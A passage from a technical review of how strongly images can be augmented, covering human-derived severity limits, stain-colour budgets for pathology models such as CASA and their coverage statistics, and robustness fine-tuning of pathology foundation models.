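Each limit leads to a requirement for the vision system. The correctness requirement is that the system must be at least as accurate on images altered within the limit as on the originals. The prediction requirement is that the system must keep its original answer at least as often for all changes within the limit as for barely visible ones. Engineers can check the prediction requirement on unlabelled images.

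A system can meet the requirement for stable accuracy and fail the one for consistent answers. If it misjudges 10 of 100 original images and then the altered versions of 10 others, its accuracy is 90% both times, but it has changed its answer on 20 images.

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four of the transforms on the much smaller and blurrier images of CIFAR-10:

| Transform | ImageNet, correctness | ImageNet, predictions | CIFAR-10, correctness | CIFAR-10, predictions |
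|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

On ImageNet, people's answers under frost remained stable up to a visual change of 0.91, but their accuracy started to fall at a visual change of 0.84. This is odd, because people cannot become less accurate without changing some of their answers. The two tests probably differ in sensitivity, so the second decimal place is not very reliable.

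The limits also depend on the size of the experiment. A small study can miss a modest drop in accuracy and so produce a more generous limit than a large one, whereas a safety requirement should be stricter when there is less evidence. Each limit is also based on an average over many images, so a particular photograph may become unrecognisable well below it.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met either requirement with 95% confidence. Accuracy fell by about half a point or less on ImageNet and by 0.8 to 8 points on CIFAR-10. The statistical rule adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimated loss and requires the result to be zero or below, so even a network whose measured accuracy did not change would fail.

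ImageNet-C's brightness changes go beyond these human limits, while its noise, defocus blur and frost do not reach them. Hu and colleagues used the limits only for testing and left open whether training a network up to them would help it pass the tests.

### From cars to cell nuclei

According to Hu and colleagues, each limit is specific to a task, a transform and a kind of image. They found similar curves with random subsets of 60% of their ImageNet photographs, so the limits should hold for other photographs of the same kind. This is a weak test, because each subset shares its images with the full set. The limits do not hold for CIFAR-10, where the frost limit for predictions drops from 0.91 to 0.61 for the same task and transform.

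A change of task can matter even more. A car is still a car in a darker photograph, but the darkness of a nucleus in a tissue slide can be part of the diagnosis. Suppose, to simplify, that a pathologist calls a nucleus abnormal if its brightness is below 0.3. Adding 0.1 to every pixel moves a nucleus from 0.25 to 0.35 and makes its label wrong, although the same change would barely affect anyone's ability to recognise a car. If the pathologist instead compares each nucleus with the surrounding tissue, the brightening is harmless because it affects both equally, but a strong reduction in contrast could make the label wrong.

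The visual change score cannot distinguish these cases because it measures how much of the image's information survives, not whether the information needed for the diagnosis does. Fading one abnormal nucleus among hundreds of normal ones would barely change the score but could make the label wrong.

Setting a useful limit for pathology would therefore require a separate experiment in which pathologists answer the actual diagnostic question about tissue slides, with more than 200 milliseconds to view each one. Hu and colleagues collected 10,000 answers per transform from online workers, and collecting as many from pathologists would be much more expensive. The experiment would show how much a slide's appearance can change without affecting the diagnosis. Estimating how much change to expect in practice would still require measurements from several hospitals.

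### One limit for all, or one for each class or image

Suppose one photograph of a car stays recognisable in crops that keep only 10% of the image, a second car photograph needs 50%, and a photograph of strawberries needs only 8%. A single safe limit for all three is 50%, which rules out most of the useful crops of the strawberries. Setting a limit for each class allows the smaller strawberry crops but still restricts the first car to 50%. Setting a limit for each image would suit all three, but a person or an algorithm would have to find each limit.

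Many current methods still use fixed ranges. *ActiveAugment* (2026) chooses among transforms at low, medium and high intensity during training, with ranges set by rules of thumb. The paper uses a measure of image similarity to confirm that the three levels look different. The method assumes, without checking, that the candidate transforms preserve labels. The levels also do not always increase in severity, since low brightness gives a dark image while medium brightness gives one close to the original.

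*Ctrl-A* (2026) sets a separate strength for each transform by measuring the current model's accuracy on altered images. It tries ten strengths on about 1,000 images and selects the one at which accuracy falls to a chosen fraction of its value without the transform. This fits the strength to the model, but the altered images keep their original labels. If the model has learned to call an image cropped to a wheel a car, that counts as correct, and the method may then make the crops stronger.

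For limits that vary by image, Xiao, Yu and Yu (2025), in *Sample-aware RandAugment*, use the model's confidence. Half of each training batch receives transforms of random strength. For the other half, the strength is

m = p^γ,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class of the unaltered image, and γ adjusts for the number of classes. With γ = 1, an image that the model recognises with a probability of 0.9 receives transforms at 90% of their maximum strength, and one with a probability of 0.2 receives them at 20%. The maximum itself is fixed in advance, for example at 30° for rotation.

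With a ResNet-50, this reached 78.3% on ImageNet, against 78.1% for RandAugment. The gains were larger on food photographs (87.0% against 86.0%) and on a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes (46.8% against 45.2%). Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the transformed images still match their labels. Confidence in the original image is a poor guide to this, because a clearly written 6 would be rotated the most, and only the fixed maximum of 30° prevents it from becoming a 9.

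Another option is to allow strong transforms but lower the confidence of the label. A crop that shows very little of a car might then carry the label "car" with a probability of 60% instead of 100%. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) uses data on human vision and the accuracy of a separate model to decide how quickly confidence should fall as a transform gets stronger. Lowering the confidence helped when training used a single type of transform, but the benefit vanished when training mixed many types, as most modern augmentation schemes do.

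*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a smaller gap between the best and worst classes on five datasets. This is a good sign only if the worst classes improve, because the gap can also shrink when the best ones decline.

Setting different limits for each class can also cause errors when a model moves to a new hospital. Suppose healthy tissue remains recognisable under strong blur but cancerous tissue does not, so an engineer blurs healthy patches strongly and cancerous ones only slightly. The labels all remain correct, but every strongly blurred patch is healthy. A network can therefore learn to treat blur as a sign of healthy tissue and miss tumours at a hospital whose scanner is out of focus. Using the stricter limit for both classes avoids this, but makes the healthy patches less varied.

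## A severity budget estimated from hospital data

The limits discussed so far depend on how much an input can change before its label is wrong. Hong instead bases a limit for stain colour on how much the colour varies among images from several hospitals. The method, Calibrated Adversarial Stain Augmentation (CASA), trains a tumour detector on the most damaging stain changes within a severity budget. Hong sets the budget from measurements of 1,000 training images and concludes that each stain parameter of a new hospital falls within its budget with at least 95% confidence. If that is right, an engineer can set the budget before seeing any slides from the new hospital.

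### The worst-case stain

CASA builds on the Beer–Lambert model of dyed tissue. Let W be a table with one column for haematoxylin and one for eosin, each listing how strongly the dye absorbs red, green and blue light. Each column has length 1, so it gives the direction of the dye's colour but not its amount. Let h be the amounts of the two dyes at a pixel, and I₀ the brightness of unstained glass. The pixel's colour is then I₀ · exp(−Wh), and CASA changes it to

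x′ = I₀ · exp(−(W + δ_W)(h ⊙ (1 + δ_h))),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The term δ_W turns the directions of the dyes, which changes their hue, and δ_h makes each dye stronger or weaker. A δ_h of 0.5 for haematoxylin, for example, adds 50% to its amount.

For each batch of images, training looks for the stain that maximises the loss,

max ℓ(f(x′), y), over all ‖δ_W‖ ≤ τ_W and ‖δ_h‖ ≤ τ_H,

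and then updates the network to reduce that loss. The two budgets are τ_W for direction and τ_H for concentration. CASA searches with five steps of projected gradient descent. Each step works out which small change of stain would raise the loss fastest, makes that change, and moves back to the edge of the budget if it has gone too far. Five steps usually find a harmful stain, though not necessarily the worst one.

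### Two budgets from 1,000 images

Hong estimates the budgets as follows:

1. Estimate the stain directions Wᵢ and the dye amounts hᵢ of each of the 1,000 images with the Macenko method, which infers the colours of the dyes from the image itself.
2. Measure the angle αᵢ between Wᵢ and the average stain directions.
3. Divide the image's 99th-percentile dye amount by the average one. This gives a ratio rᵢ, and |rᵢ − 1| is the image's deviation in concentration.
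4. Sort the 1,000 angles and the 1,000 concentration deviations, and take a value near the top of each list as the budget.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality determines how near the top. Let F(t) be the share of all images whose deviation is at most t, and Fₙ(t) the same share in a sample of n images. The inequality limits the chance that the sample is misleading at any t:

P(the largest gap between Fₙ(t) and F(t) exceeds ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

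Hong wants both budgets to be valid with a probability of at least 1 − β, and so allows each a failure probability of β/2. Solving 2e^(−2nε²) = β/2 for ε gives √(ln(4/β) / (2n)). With β = 0.05 and n = 1,000,

ε = √(ln 80 / 2000) = √(4.382 / 2000) ≈ 0.047.

To cover 95% of all images, the budget has to cover 95% of the sample plus this margin of 4.7 points, or the 0.997 quantile. In a sorted list of 1,000 deviations, that is the 997th value. The resulting budgets are τ_W = 0.353 radians (20.2°) and τ_H = 0.987.

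Only three images in the sample exceed each budget, so a few unusual patches determine its size. Those patches may be unusual because of their tissue rather than their staining. *ContriMix* (2023), which presents another stain augmentation method for the same dataset, describes strong colour variation in patches that have many red blood cells, lie near the edge of the tissue, or are full of dark immune cells.

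### Accuracy at one hospital

Hong trained a DenseNet-121 from scratch on data from the three training hospitals in Camelyon17-WILDS and tested it on data from the fifth hospital, with five runs per method. The worst group is presumably the test slide with the lowest accuracy, since Hong describes the scores as slide-level.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CASA | 93.9 ± 1.6% | 84.9 ± 0.9% |
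| Strong random stain jitter | 88.4 ± 7.3% | 76.1 ± 13.5% |
| RandStainNA (jitter combined with normalisation) | 85.2 ± 6.7% | 57.6 ± 21.3% |
| Light random stain jitter | 80.4 ± 6.6% | 66.1 ± 10.3% |
| Recolouring every image to one template | 78.0 ± 14.7% | 46.0 ± 17.5% |
| Stain changes that lower the loss | 71.4 ± 12.7% | 43.2 ± 14.5% |
| DANN | 69.8 ± 4.1% | 53.1 ± 5.8% |
| ERM | 63.9 ± 11.3% | 36.1 ± 9.4% |
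| AdvST (worst-case hue, contrast and sharpness) | 56.4 ± 7.1% | 31.7 ± 14.9% |

CASA has the highest average, but its lead of 5.5 points over strong stain jitter is uncertain. If the ± values are standard deviations, a standard test implies that two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about 17% of the time. CASA's smaller spread between runs is less likely to be due to chance. It also matters in practice, because a hospital installs only one network, which may come from a bad run.

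Hong attributes CASA's lead over random jitter to the worst-case search, but CASA's wider range of stain changes could also explain it. Strong jitter changes only the amounts of the dyes, and by much less than CASA's budget allows, while CASA also turns their directions. Hong reports no run with random draws from CASA's own budgets, which would have separated the two effects. The version that searches for stain changes that lower the loss uses the same parameters and scored 22.5 points less, so training on changes that raise the loss evidently helps the network more than training on changes that lower it. Hong also trained CASA with only one pair of budgets, so the experiments do not show that the estimated values work better than, for instance, half those values.

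Most of the baselines agree with other published results. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, report 70.8% for ERM without augmentation and 68.4% for DANN. Gao and colleagues reported 65.2% for ERM and 90.5% for stain jitter, though *ContriMix* lists 92.1% for stain jitter from an earlier version of Gao and colleagues' work. CASA's lead over that last figure is 1.8 points. ContriMix reached 94.6 ± 1.2% over ten runs with the same type of network. It gives each training patch the stain colours of another, and needs neither a worst-case search nor a budget. These comparisons are rough, because Hong may average over slides where others average over patches.

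AdvST did worse than ERM, and Hong concludes that adversarial augmentation helps only if it is specific to stains. The 7.5-point difference is again small given the spread across five runs. The table also leaves out random generic transforms, so the conclusion does not extend to them. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, RandAugment combined with Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%. They note that their augmentation includes colour jitter, so part of its benefit may come from imitating stains. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) also found that AugMix and RandAugment improved most of its measures on Camelyon17.

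All of Hong's results come from a single test hospital, and the ± values describe the variation between training runs there. The methods could rank differently at another hospital. ContriMix beat stain jitter by 2.5 points at the fifth hospital but was 0.8 points behind at the fourth (91.9% against 92.7%). Hong gives no results for the fourth hospital and does not report whether the fifth hospital's stains fall within the two budgets. That check would have directly tested the coverage claim, though on only one case.

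### Does the budget cover a new hospital?

The DKW inequality requires independent draws from one distribution, as *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025) states when applying it to an unrelated problem. Hong's images come from three hospitals. If they are random draws from the roughly 302,000 training patches, the calculation holds for another random patch from the same three hospitals, but not for one from a fourth. Suppose a fourth hospital uses haematoxylin from another manufacturer, which rotates the stain direction by 30°. A million images from the first three hospitals would reduce ε to about 0.0015, but the estimated budget would still not account for the new dye.

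Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, analyse the general form of this structure, in which there are several observations from each of k groups and one new observation from a new group. If any group has supplied more than one observation, the new one is not exchangeable with the pooled data, meaning that it is not just another draw from the pool. They show that ranges based on pooled data approach the right coverage as the number of groups grows, whatever the number of observations in each. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) poses the same problem for a child from an unsampled classroom.

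So the n in the formula should count hospitals. Hong does not make this calculation, but it needs only the formula above. For three hospitals,

ε = √(ln 80 / 6) ≈ 0.85,

and the budget would have to sit at a quantile level of 0.95 + 0.85 = 1.80. Quantile levels stop at 1, so three hospitals give no budget at all. To bring the level down to 1, ε must be at most 0.05, which takes ln 80 / (2 · 0.05²) ≈ 876.4 and therefore 877 hospitals.

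That number is so high partly because the inequality limits the error at every possible threshold at once, while a budget needs only one threshold. A ranking argument needs far fewer hospitals. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas take one random observation from each group and need at least 2/0.05 − 1 = 39 groups to set a lower and an upper limit with 95% coverage. A budget has only an upper limit, so 19 hospitals are enough. If deviations are measured from a fixed reference, a twentieth hospital from the same population has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking highest, as in the earlier example of brightness offsets.

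| Hospitals measured | ε | Quantile level for 95% | Chance that the next hospital is within the largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.80 (impossible) | 75% |
| 19 | 0.34 | 1.29 (impossible) | 95% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.10 (impossible) | 99% |
| 877 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 99.9% |

The chances in the last column are averages over all the samples of hospitals that could have been measured. With three hospitals, the chance is 75% for one stain parameter, and only 50% is guaranteed for both together. Hong's formula is for a stricter budget, one that covers 95% of the population in all but a few unlucky samples. Even that takes only 72 hospitals if the budget is the largest deviation among them. Such a budget falls short only if all 72 are within the most typical 95% of the population, and the chance of that is 0.95⁷², or about 2.5%, the same risk that Hong allows for each budget.

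Accuracy also fell when ContriMix was trained on fewer hospitals. It scored 94.6% at the fifth hospital after training on three hospitals, 88.8% after two and 86.9% after one, although the smaller training sets also contained fewer images.

Even with enough hospitals, two budgets that each cover 95% of hospitals may together cover only 90%, because the 5% that exceed the direction budget may be different from the 5% that exceed the concentration budget. Hong's correction for having two budgets (the 4 in ln(4/β)) doesn't change this, because it accounts only for the risk that the sample is misleading. With that 5% risk included, the guaranteed chance that a new case falls within both budgets is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Each budget could cover 97.5% to give joint coverage of 95%, but the quantile level for 1,000 draws would then be 1.02, above the maximum of 1. The formula would require 3,506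 independent draws.

Coverage also does not limit the number of errors. Hong argues that a model trained on the hardest stains within a range should work at any hospital within that range, but training only reduces the loss on the stains that a five-step search finds. The model has no certified minimum accuracy on the other stains in the range.

### What a budget of 0.987 permits

With a concentration budget of 0.987, CASA can multiply the amount of a dye by any number from 0.013 to 1.987, so it can nearly double the haematoxylin or remove about 99% of it.

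Removing that much haematoxylin can make a nucleus disappear. With the absorption numbers from the earlier stain example, a nucleus with one unit of haematoxylin and half a unit of eosin has the colour (0.50, 0.30, 0.71), and surrounding tissue with the same eosin but no haematoxylin has the colour (0.97, 0.61, 0.95). With only 1.3% of its haematoxylin left, the nucleus becomes (0.96, 0.60, 0.94), which differs from its surroundings by less than 0.01 in every channel. Hardly anyone would see the difference. If the nuclei were the evidence for cancer, the patch is still labelled "tumour" although that evidence is no longer visible.

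Too much dye can also obscure detail. *An international study of stain variability in histopathology* (Dunn, Brettle and colleagues, 2025) describes the criteria of a British quality scheme. Haematoxylin must be strong enough to show the detail inside nuclei but not so strong that it hides their granular texture, and eosin must not be so strong that it obscures the nuclei.

The lower limit of 0.013 may be a by-product of the way Hong measures concentration. The ratio rᵢ cannot fall below 0, so |rᵢ − 1| is at most 1 for pale images but has no upper limit for dark ones. The 997th value could therefore come from an image with about twice the average amount of dye. CASA then applies the same deviation below the average, where it means almost no dye. If the budget treated halving as the opposite of doubling, it would run from about 0.50 to 1.99. Hong does not report separate distributions for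 pale and dark images, so an almost blank patch could also have set the budget.

Extreme values do more harm in worst-case training than in random jitter. Random draws from such a range would seldom land near its lower end, but a search for high loss may well land there, because a network cannot recognise nuclei that are no longer visible. CASA's high accuracy suggests that this did not ruin its training, possibly because five steps seldom reach the edge of the budget or because enough patches stay legible. Hong reports neither the size of the changes the search produced nor any check by pathologists. For ContriMix, a pathologist examined 80 synthetic patches and found no artefacts or changes that would hinder a diagnosis, but those patches had colours taken from real tissue.

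### Measuring real stains

A protocol from March 2026 ties severity to stains that laboratories have actually produced. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models*, start from a collection of aligned tissue images that cover 13 staining conditions and seven slide scanners. They left out two conditions in which the tissue had spent a night in haematoxylin, because they considered the result unrealistically dark. The protocol has three steps:

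1. Measure the dye directions and intensities for each combination of stain and scanner, and choose reference conditions from them. Schoenpflug and colleagues chose the palest and the darkest staining, one condition in which the two dyes have similar colours, and one in which their colours are distinct.
2. Measure the same properties on every slide of the test set.
3. Recolour the test slides to match each reference condition, and compare a model's performance across the conditions.

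The measurements also give a scale for judging CASA's budgets. In the table, the test slides come from 738 patients with bowel cancer.

| | Reference conditions | Test slides | CASA's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haematoxylin, strongest divided by weakest | 4.7 | 5.4 | About 150 |
| Eosin, strongest divided by weakest | 3.2 | 4.8 | About 150 |
| Stain direction | Dyes 5.0° to 15.9° apart | Dyes 5.1° to 23.6° apart | Turn of up to 20.2° |

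CASA's upper limit looks modest by comparison, because turning the palest reference condition into the darkest takes 4.7 times as much haematoxylin and CASA cannot double it. Its range for the amount of stain is excessive only at the pale end. The direction budget is also large. If it applies to each dye separately, and if the dyes in Camelyon17 are as close in colour as on many of these slides, CASA could give haematoxylin the colour of eosin. The nuclei would then differ from their surroundings only in darkness.

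Schoenpflug and colleagues applied the protocol to 306 models that predict microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some bowel cancers. On the original slides, their AUROC ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. The AUROC gap between a model's best and worst staining conditions ranged from 0.007 to 0.079, and models with a high AUROC were only slightly more stable (the correlation between AUROC and the gap was −0.28 in the main results and −0.22 in the abstract). The median loss from a change in stain was under 0.6 points in every condition, but one model lost 7.8 points when the dyes had similar colours. Darker staining gave the best result for 127 models, compared with 65 for the original staining.

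The protocol tests finished models and does not train them, but its measured range could serve as a severity budget. That budget would not guarantee coverage, because the 13 staining conditions are not a random sample of laboratories and some test slides already lie outside the reference range. The simulation also omits blur, tissue folds and other faults, and it does not model blood or dead tissue well.

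Larger surveys come closer to the sample that a coverage claim needs. For *Staining normalization in histopathology*, Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2026) sent samples from the same blocks of colon, kidney and skin to 66 laboratories for routine staining. Dunn, Brettle and colleagues did the same with cow intestine and 247 laboratories. By the ranking argument, if the next laboratory belongs to the same population, the largest deviation in such a survey would cover it with a probability of 98.5% for 66 laboratories and 99.6% for 247.

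Expert assessors also scored every slide in the survey of 247 laboratories out of 10, and none fell below the pass mark of 5. On a scale of colour difference where 2 to 10 units is visible at a glance, all the slides were within 10 units of the average and 94% were within 5. A budget drawn from these slides would therefore stay within staining that experts accept. But the laboratories all belong to a quality scheme, and each contributed only one slide, all recorded on the same scanner. Schoenpflug and colleagues found that the angle between the dyes varied about twice as much between scanners as between staining conditions, so a survey with one scanner probably misses much of that variation. There is also no universally accepted objective standard for adequate staining, according to *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project*.

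A hospital can also measure its own stain before it installs a model. *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology* describes glass slides with a film that takes up dye in proportion to the staining time, much as liver tissue does. Because the film is always the same, any difference in its colour comes from the staining and not from the patient. Engineers could then check whether the hospital lies within the training range instead of relying on a probability that it does. If the hospital supplies a few of its own images, methods such as *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) can set a range for its next image, with coverage that holds on average over hospitals.

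## Do stronger base models gain less?

Gao and colleagues found that stain jitter raised accuracy at the fifth Camelyon17 hospital by 25.3 points for a DenseNet trained from scratch, but by only 1.1 points for a large CLIP model. Part of the difference arises because the CLIP model already classified 96.0% of the patches correctly without the jitter, so it could gain at most 4 points.

Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, give a stricter version of this limit. Let R(f) be the error rate of a model f on some population of images, and R* the lowest error rate that any model of the same type can reach. The augmented model cannot do better than R*, so

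R(base) − R(augmented) ≤ R(base) − R*.

The left side is the gain from augmentation, and the right side is the base model's avoidable error. If 2% of the patches were too ambiguous for any model of CLIP's type, stain jitter could have gained at most 2 points. A weak model can also have little to gain. For example, a small network with 20% error has no avoidable error if no network of its design does better.

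Augmentation can raise accuracy by at most the model's error rate, which differs between populations of images. The baseline in *WILDS* had an error of 6.8% at the hospitals it was trained on and 29.7% at the fifth hospital, which was new to it. Accuracy at the training hospitals is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can gain at a new one.

The inequality also doesn't guarantee a minimum gain. Stain jitter removed 73% of the DenseNet's errors at the fifth hospital and 28% of the CLIP model's. The stronger model gained less even relative to the errors it had before augmentation, perhaps because a larger share of them were unavoidable.

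### Generated images and ordinary accuracy

Kua and Song tested the idea with generated images instead of transformed ones. They trained four image generators on each of six datasets, added the generated images to the training data, and trained four types of classifier on the mixtures. Neither the generators nor the classifiers used outside data. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so the results do not cover accuracy after a change of site.

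Kua and Song's upper limit on the classifier's avoidable error includes one term that rises as generated images are added and another that falls. The first is 2αd / (1 + α), where α is the number of generated images per real one and d is the total variation distance between the real and generated images. At α = 1 and d = 0.1, this term adds 10 percentage points to the limit. The second is a sampling term proportional to 1/√((1 + α)n), where n is the number of real images. Doubling a training set of 50,000 real images with generated ones lowers this term by only about 0.1 points, apart from a constant factor. The formula therefore cannot account for large gains, and Kua and Song use it only to interpret the direction of their results.

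Without generated images, a ResNet-18 was the most accurate classifier on CIFAR-100 and a small ConvNeXt-V2 was the least accurate. With images from the three better generators, the ConvNeXt-V2 gained the most, two transformers came next, and the ResNet-18 gained little or lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, too, the less accurate a classifier was initially, the more it gained on average. One would expect this pattern if avoidable error limited the gains.

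The order reversed on DermaMNIST, a medical dataset with 6,306 training images and only 72 in its rarest class. The ResNet-18 gained the most with two of the generators, while the other networks mostly lost accuracy. This is consistent with the ceiling argument, because a model with plenty of avoidable error can still learn nothing useful from the added images.

Extra training may also explain the CIFAR pattern more simply. Kua and Song fixed the number of passes through the data, so a larger training set meant more training steps. Networks that had not finished learning would gain from the extra steps regardless of what the added images showed. Ordinary augmentation with the same number of steps matched most of the largest gains, so generated images were rarely necessary.

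### Hospital and scanner signatures

Much of a model's avoidable error at a new hospital can come from features that identify the hospitals it was trained on. Foundation models for pathology turn a patch of tissue into a list of numbers, called features, which a smaller model uses to make a diagnosis. Two studies from 2025 show that these features also contain information about where and how the slide was prepared.

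De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology foundation models on 2,000 patches from five medical centres and five types of cancer. A simple classifier identified the right centre for 98.7% of the patches using features from Phikon, one of the ten models, and for 99.3% using features from its successor, Phikon-v2. With either model's features, it identified the right type of cancer for only 83% of the patches.

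These signatures caused diagnostic errors. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by the labels of the patches with the most similar features, then examined the misclassified patches. With Phikon-v2, the closest neighbours from the wrongly predicted class came from the same centre as the patch more than 95% of the time. The share would have been about 20% if the features had not depended on the centre.

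Scanners also leave recognisable traces in their images. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six devices and predicted from each scan whether the tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of the six predictions by the absolute value of their mean. This ratio would be 0 for a model whose predictions didn't depend on the scanner.

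Their remedy, ScanGen, leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains a small network on top of it. Training pulls together the features of the same specimen scanned on different devices and pushes apart the features of different specimens scanned on the same device.

| Foundation model | Variation between scanners | With ScanGen | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 | 0.215 | 34% |
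| Phikon | 0.389 | 0.121 | 69% |
| UNI | 0.401 | 0.318 | 21% |
| Virchow | 0.443 | 0.206 | 53% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.450 | 0.414 | 8% |

Prov-GigaPath varied the most at the start and improved the least, so initial weakness did not predict the gain. The measure of variation is somewhat unstable because Carloni and colleagues apply it to raw scores whose mean can be close to zero. But the large differences in improvement also suggest that some models' signatures are harder to remove with a small added network.

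### Ten pathology models before and after fine-tuning

The largest comparison of base models is in Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues' *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). They applied the same fine-tuning procedure to ten pathology foundation models and measured each model before and after with PathoROB, a benchmark with images of 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres.

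PathoROB's robustness index measures whether images with similar features share a biological class or a centre. For every image, the benchmark finds the images with the most similar features and counts two kinds of neighbour. SO is the number of neighbours with the same class but another centre, and OS the number with another class but the same centre. The index is

RI = SO / (SO + OS).

The index excludes neighbours that share both class and centre, or neither. With 300 SO neighbours and 100 OS neighbours, it is 0.75. It is 1 if no neighbours share a centre but differ in class. De Jong and colleagues used a different ratio that can exceed 1, so its values are not comparable with these.

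The table gives the average index over PathoROB's three datasets. The last column shows how much of its gap to a perfect score of 1 each model closed.

| Model | Before | After | Gain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.337 | 63% |
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 | 0.154 | 29% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.885 | 0.263 | 70% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.151 | 62% |
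| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.165 | 68% |
| AquaViT | 0.793 | 0.875 | 0.082 | 40% |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.106 | 56% |
| H0-mini | 0.814 | 0.868 | 0.054 | 29% |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.060 | 42% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 | 0.918 | 0.032 | 28% |

Models that started out more robust clearly gained less in absolute terms, with a correlation of −0.82 between initial index and gain. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model that starts at 0.886 can gain at most 0.114. The correlation between the initial index and the share of the gap to 1 that the model closed is only −0.26, which is weak evidence of a trend when there are only ten models.

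Phikon and Phikon-v2 began almost level, but Phikon-v2 gained more than twice as much, so the starting point does not determine the result. Most of the difference comes from lymph-node slides from the five Dutch hospitals in the Camelyon data, where Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.019 to 0.702 and Phikon's from 0.011 to 0.244. On slides of oesophageal cancer, the two ended close together, at 0.932 and 0.914.

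The share of the gap closed depends on the assumption that a model could score 1, which nobody has shown. The highest score that Filiot and colleagues list for any model is 0.928. If the practical maximum is 0.93, GenBio-PathFM and Phikon-v2 both closed 73% of the gap, and Phikon closed 34%. GenBio-PathFM may have gained little only because it was already close to that maximum, whereas Phikon still had plenty of room to improve.

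Filiot and colleagues describe their fine-tuning as lightweight and label-free, but they do not say what images it uses, what loss it minimises or whether it alters any images. Their appendix contains only further scores. Other researchers therefore cannot repeat the fine-tuning, and the results concern only how the gain depends on the base model, not how parameterised transforms affect strong and weak models.

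All four authors work for Waiv, the company that released two of the fine-tuned models, so an independent test would be valuable. They report that none of the five Camelyon hospitals supplied images for the fine-tuning. If so, the improvement on those slides extends to unfamiliar hospitals. Clustering Phikon-v2's features mostly grouped them by hospital before fine-tuning, and largely by whether tumour was present afterwards.

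Scores on practical tasks improved much less than the index did. The ten models' average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The abstract's 43% improvement in performance appears to be the average fall in a sum of rankings. Filiot and colleagues note that the index does not directly measure how well a diagnostic tool works when it is moved to a different hospital.

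### Fine-tuning on matched scans

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports a similar experiment with its published method, SPECTRA, which learns from real differences between laboratories instead of simulating them. The data are 91 slide images of the same small tissue samples, one for each combination of 13 stains and seven scanners. The researchers trained on the 50 images from ten of the stains and five of the scanners, and tested on the other 41. All 91 images show the same 16,278 locations, although slides with different stains come from neighbouring slices of tissue.

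At each step, SPECTRA selects two combinations of stain and scanner and 900 locations. For a patch from one combination, the model has to find the same location among the 900 patches from the other. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the features of patch i and candidate j, the basic loss is

−log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ),

where τ = 0.07 controls how heavily close competitors count. All the candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the model can find the right one only by its tissue. The training changes less than 5% as many weights as the original model contains.

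| Model | Index before | Index after | Share of gap to 1 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 69% |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 | 72% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 62% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 62% |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 53% |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 | 41% |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 35% |

Here the more robust models generally gained less and also closed a smaller share of the gap. Six of the seven started between 0.600 and 0.861 and ended between 0.888 and 0.909. This is consistent with a practical maximum somewhat above 0.9, but it may also be the limit of the method itself. Filiot and colleagues obtained slightly higher values for four of the five models that appear in both studies.

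The gains in the index are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. The 41 held-out images, each with a stain or scanner absent from training, provide a better check. When only the scanner differed, the models found the matching patch among 256 candidates in 75–98% of cases before fine-tuning and in at least 99% afterwards. Across stains, the success rate rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The tissue locations were not new, so the test does not cover unfamiliar patients.

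On one dataset of cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive, fine-tuning lowered scores in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points across those 20. In this archive, each tissue-source code belongs to a single type of cancer, so a model that recognises the source can guess the diagnosis. The scores may have fallen because the models stopped using this shortcut or because they lost information about the disease. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Four of the seven models also gave less reliable probabilities on average after fine-tuning.

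### Two robot policies with different weaknesses

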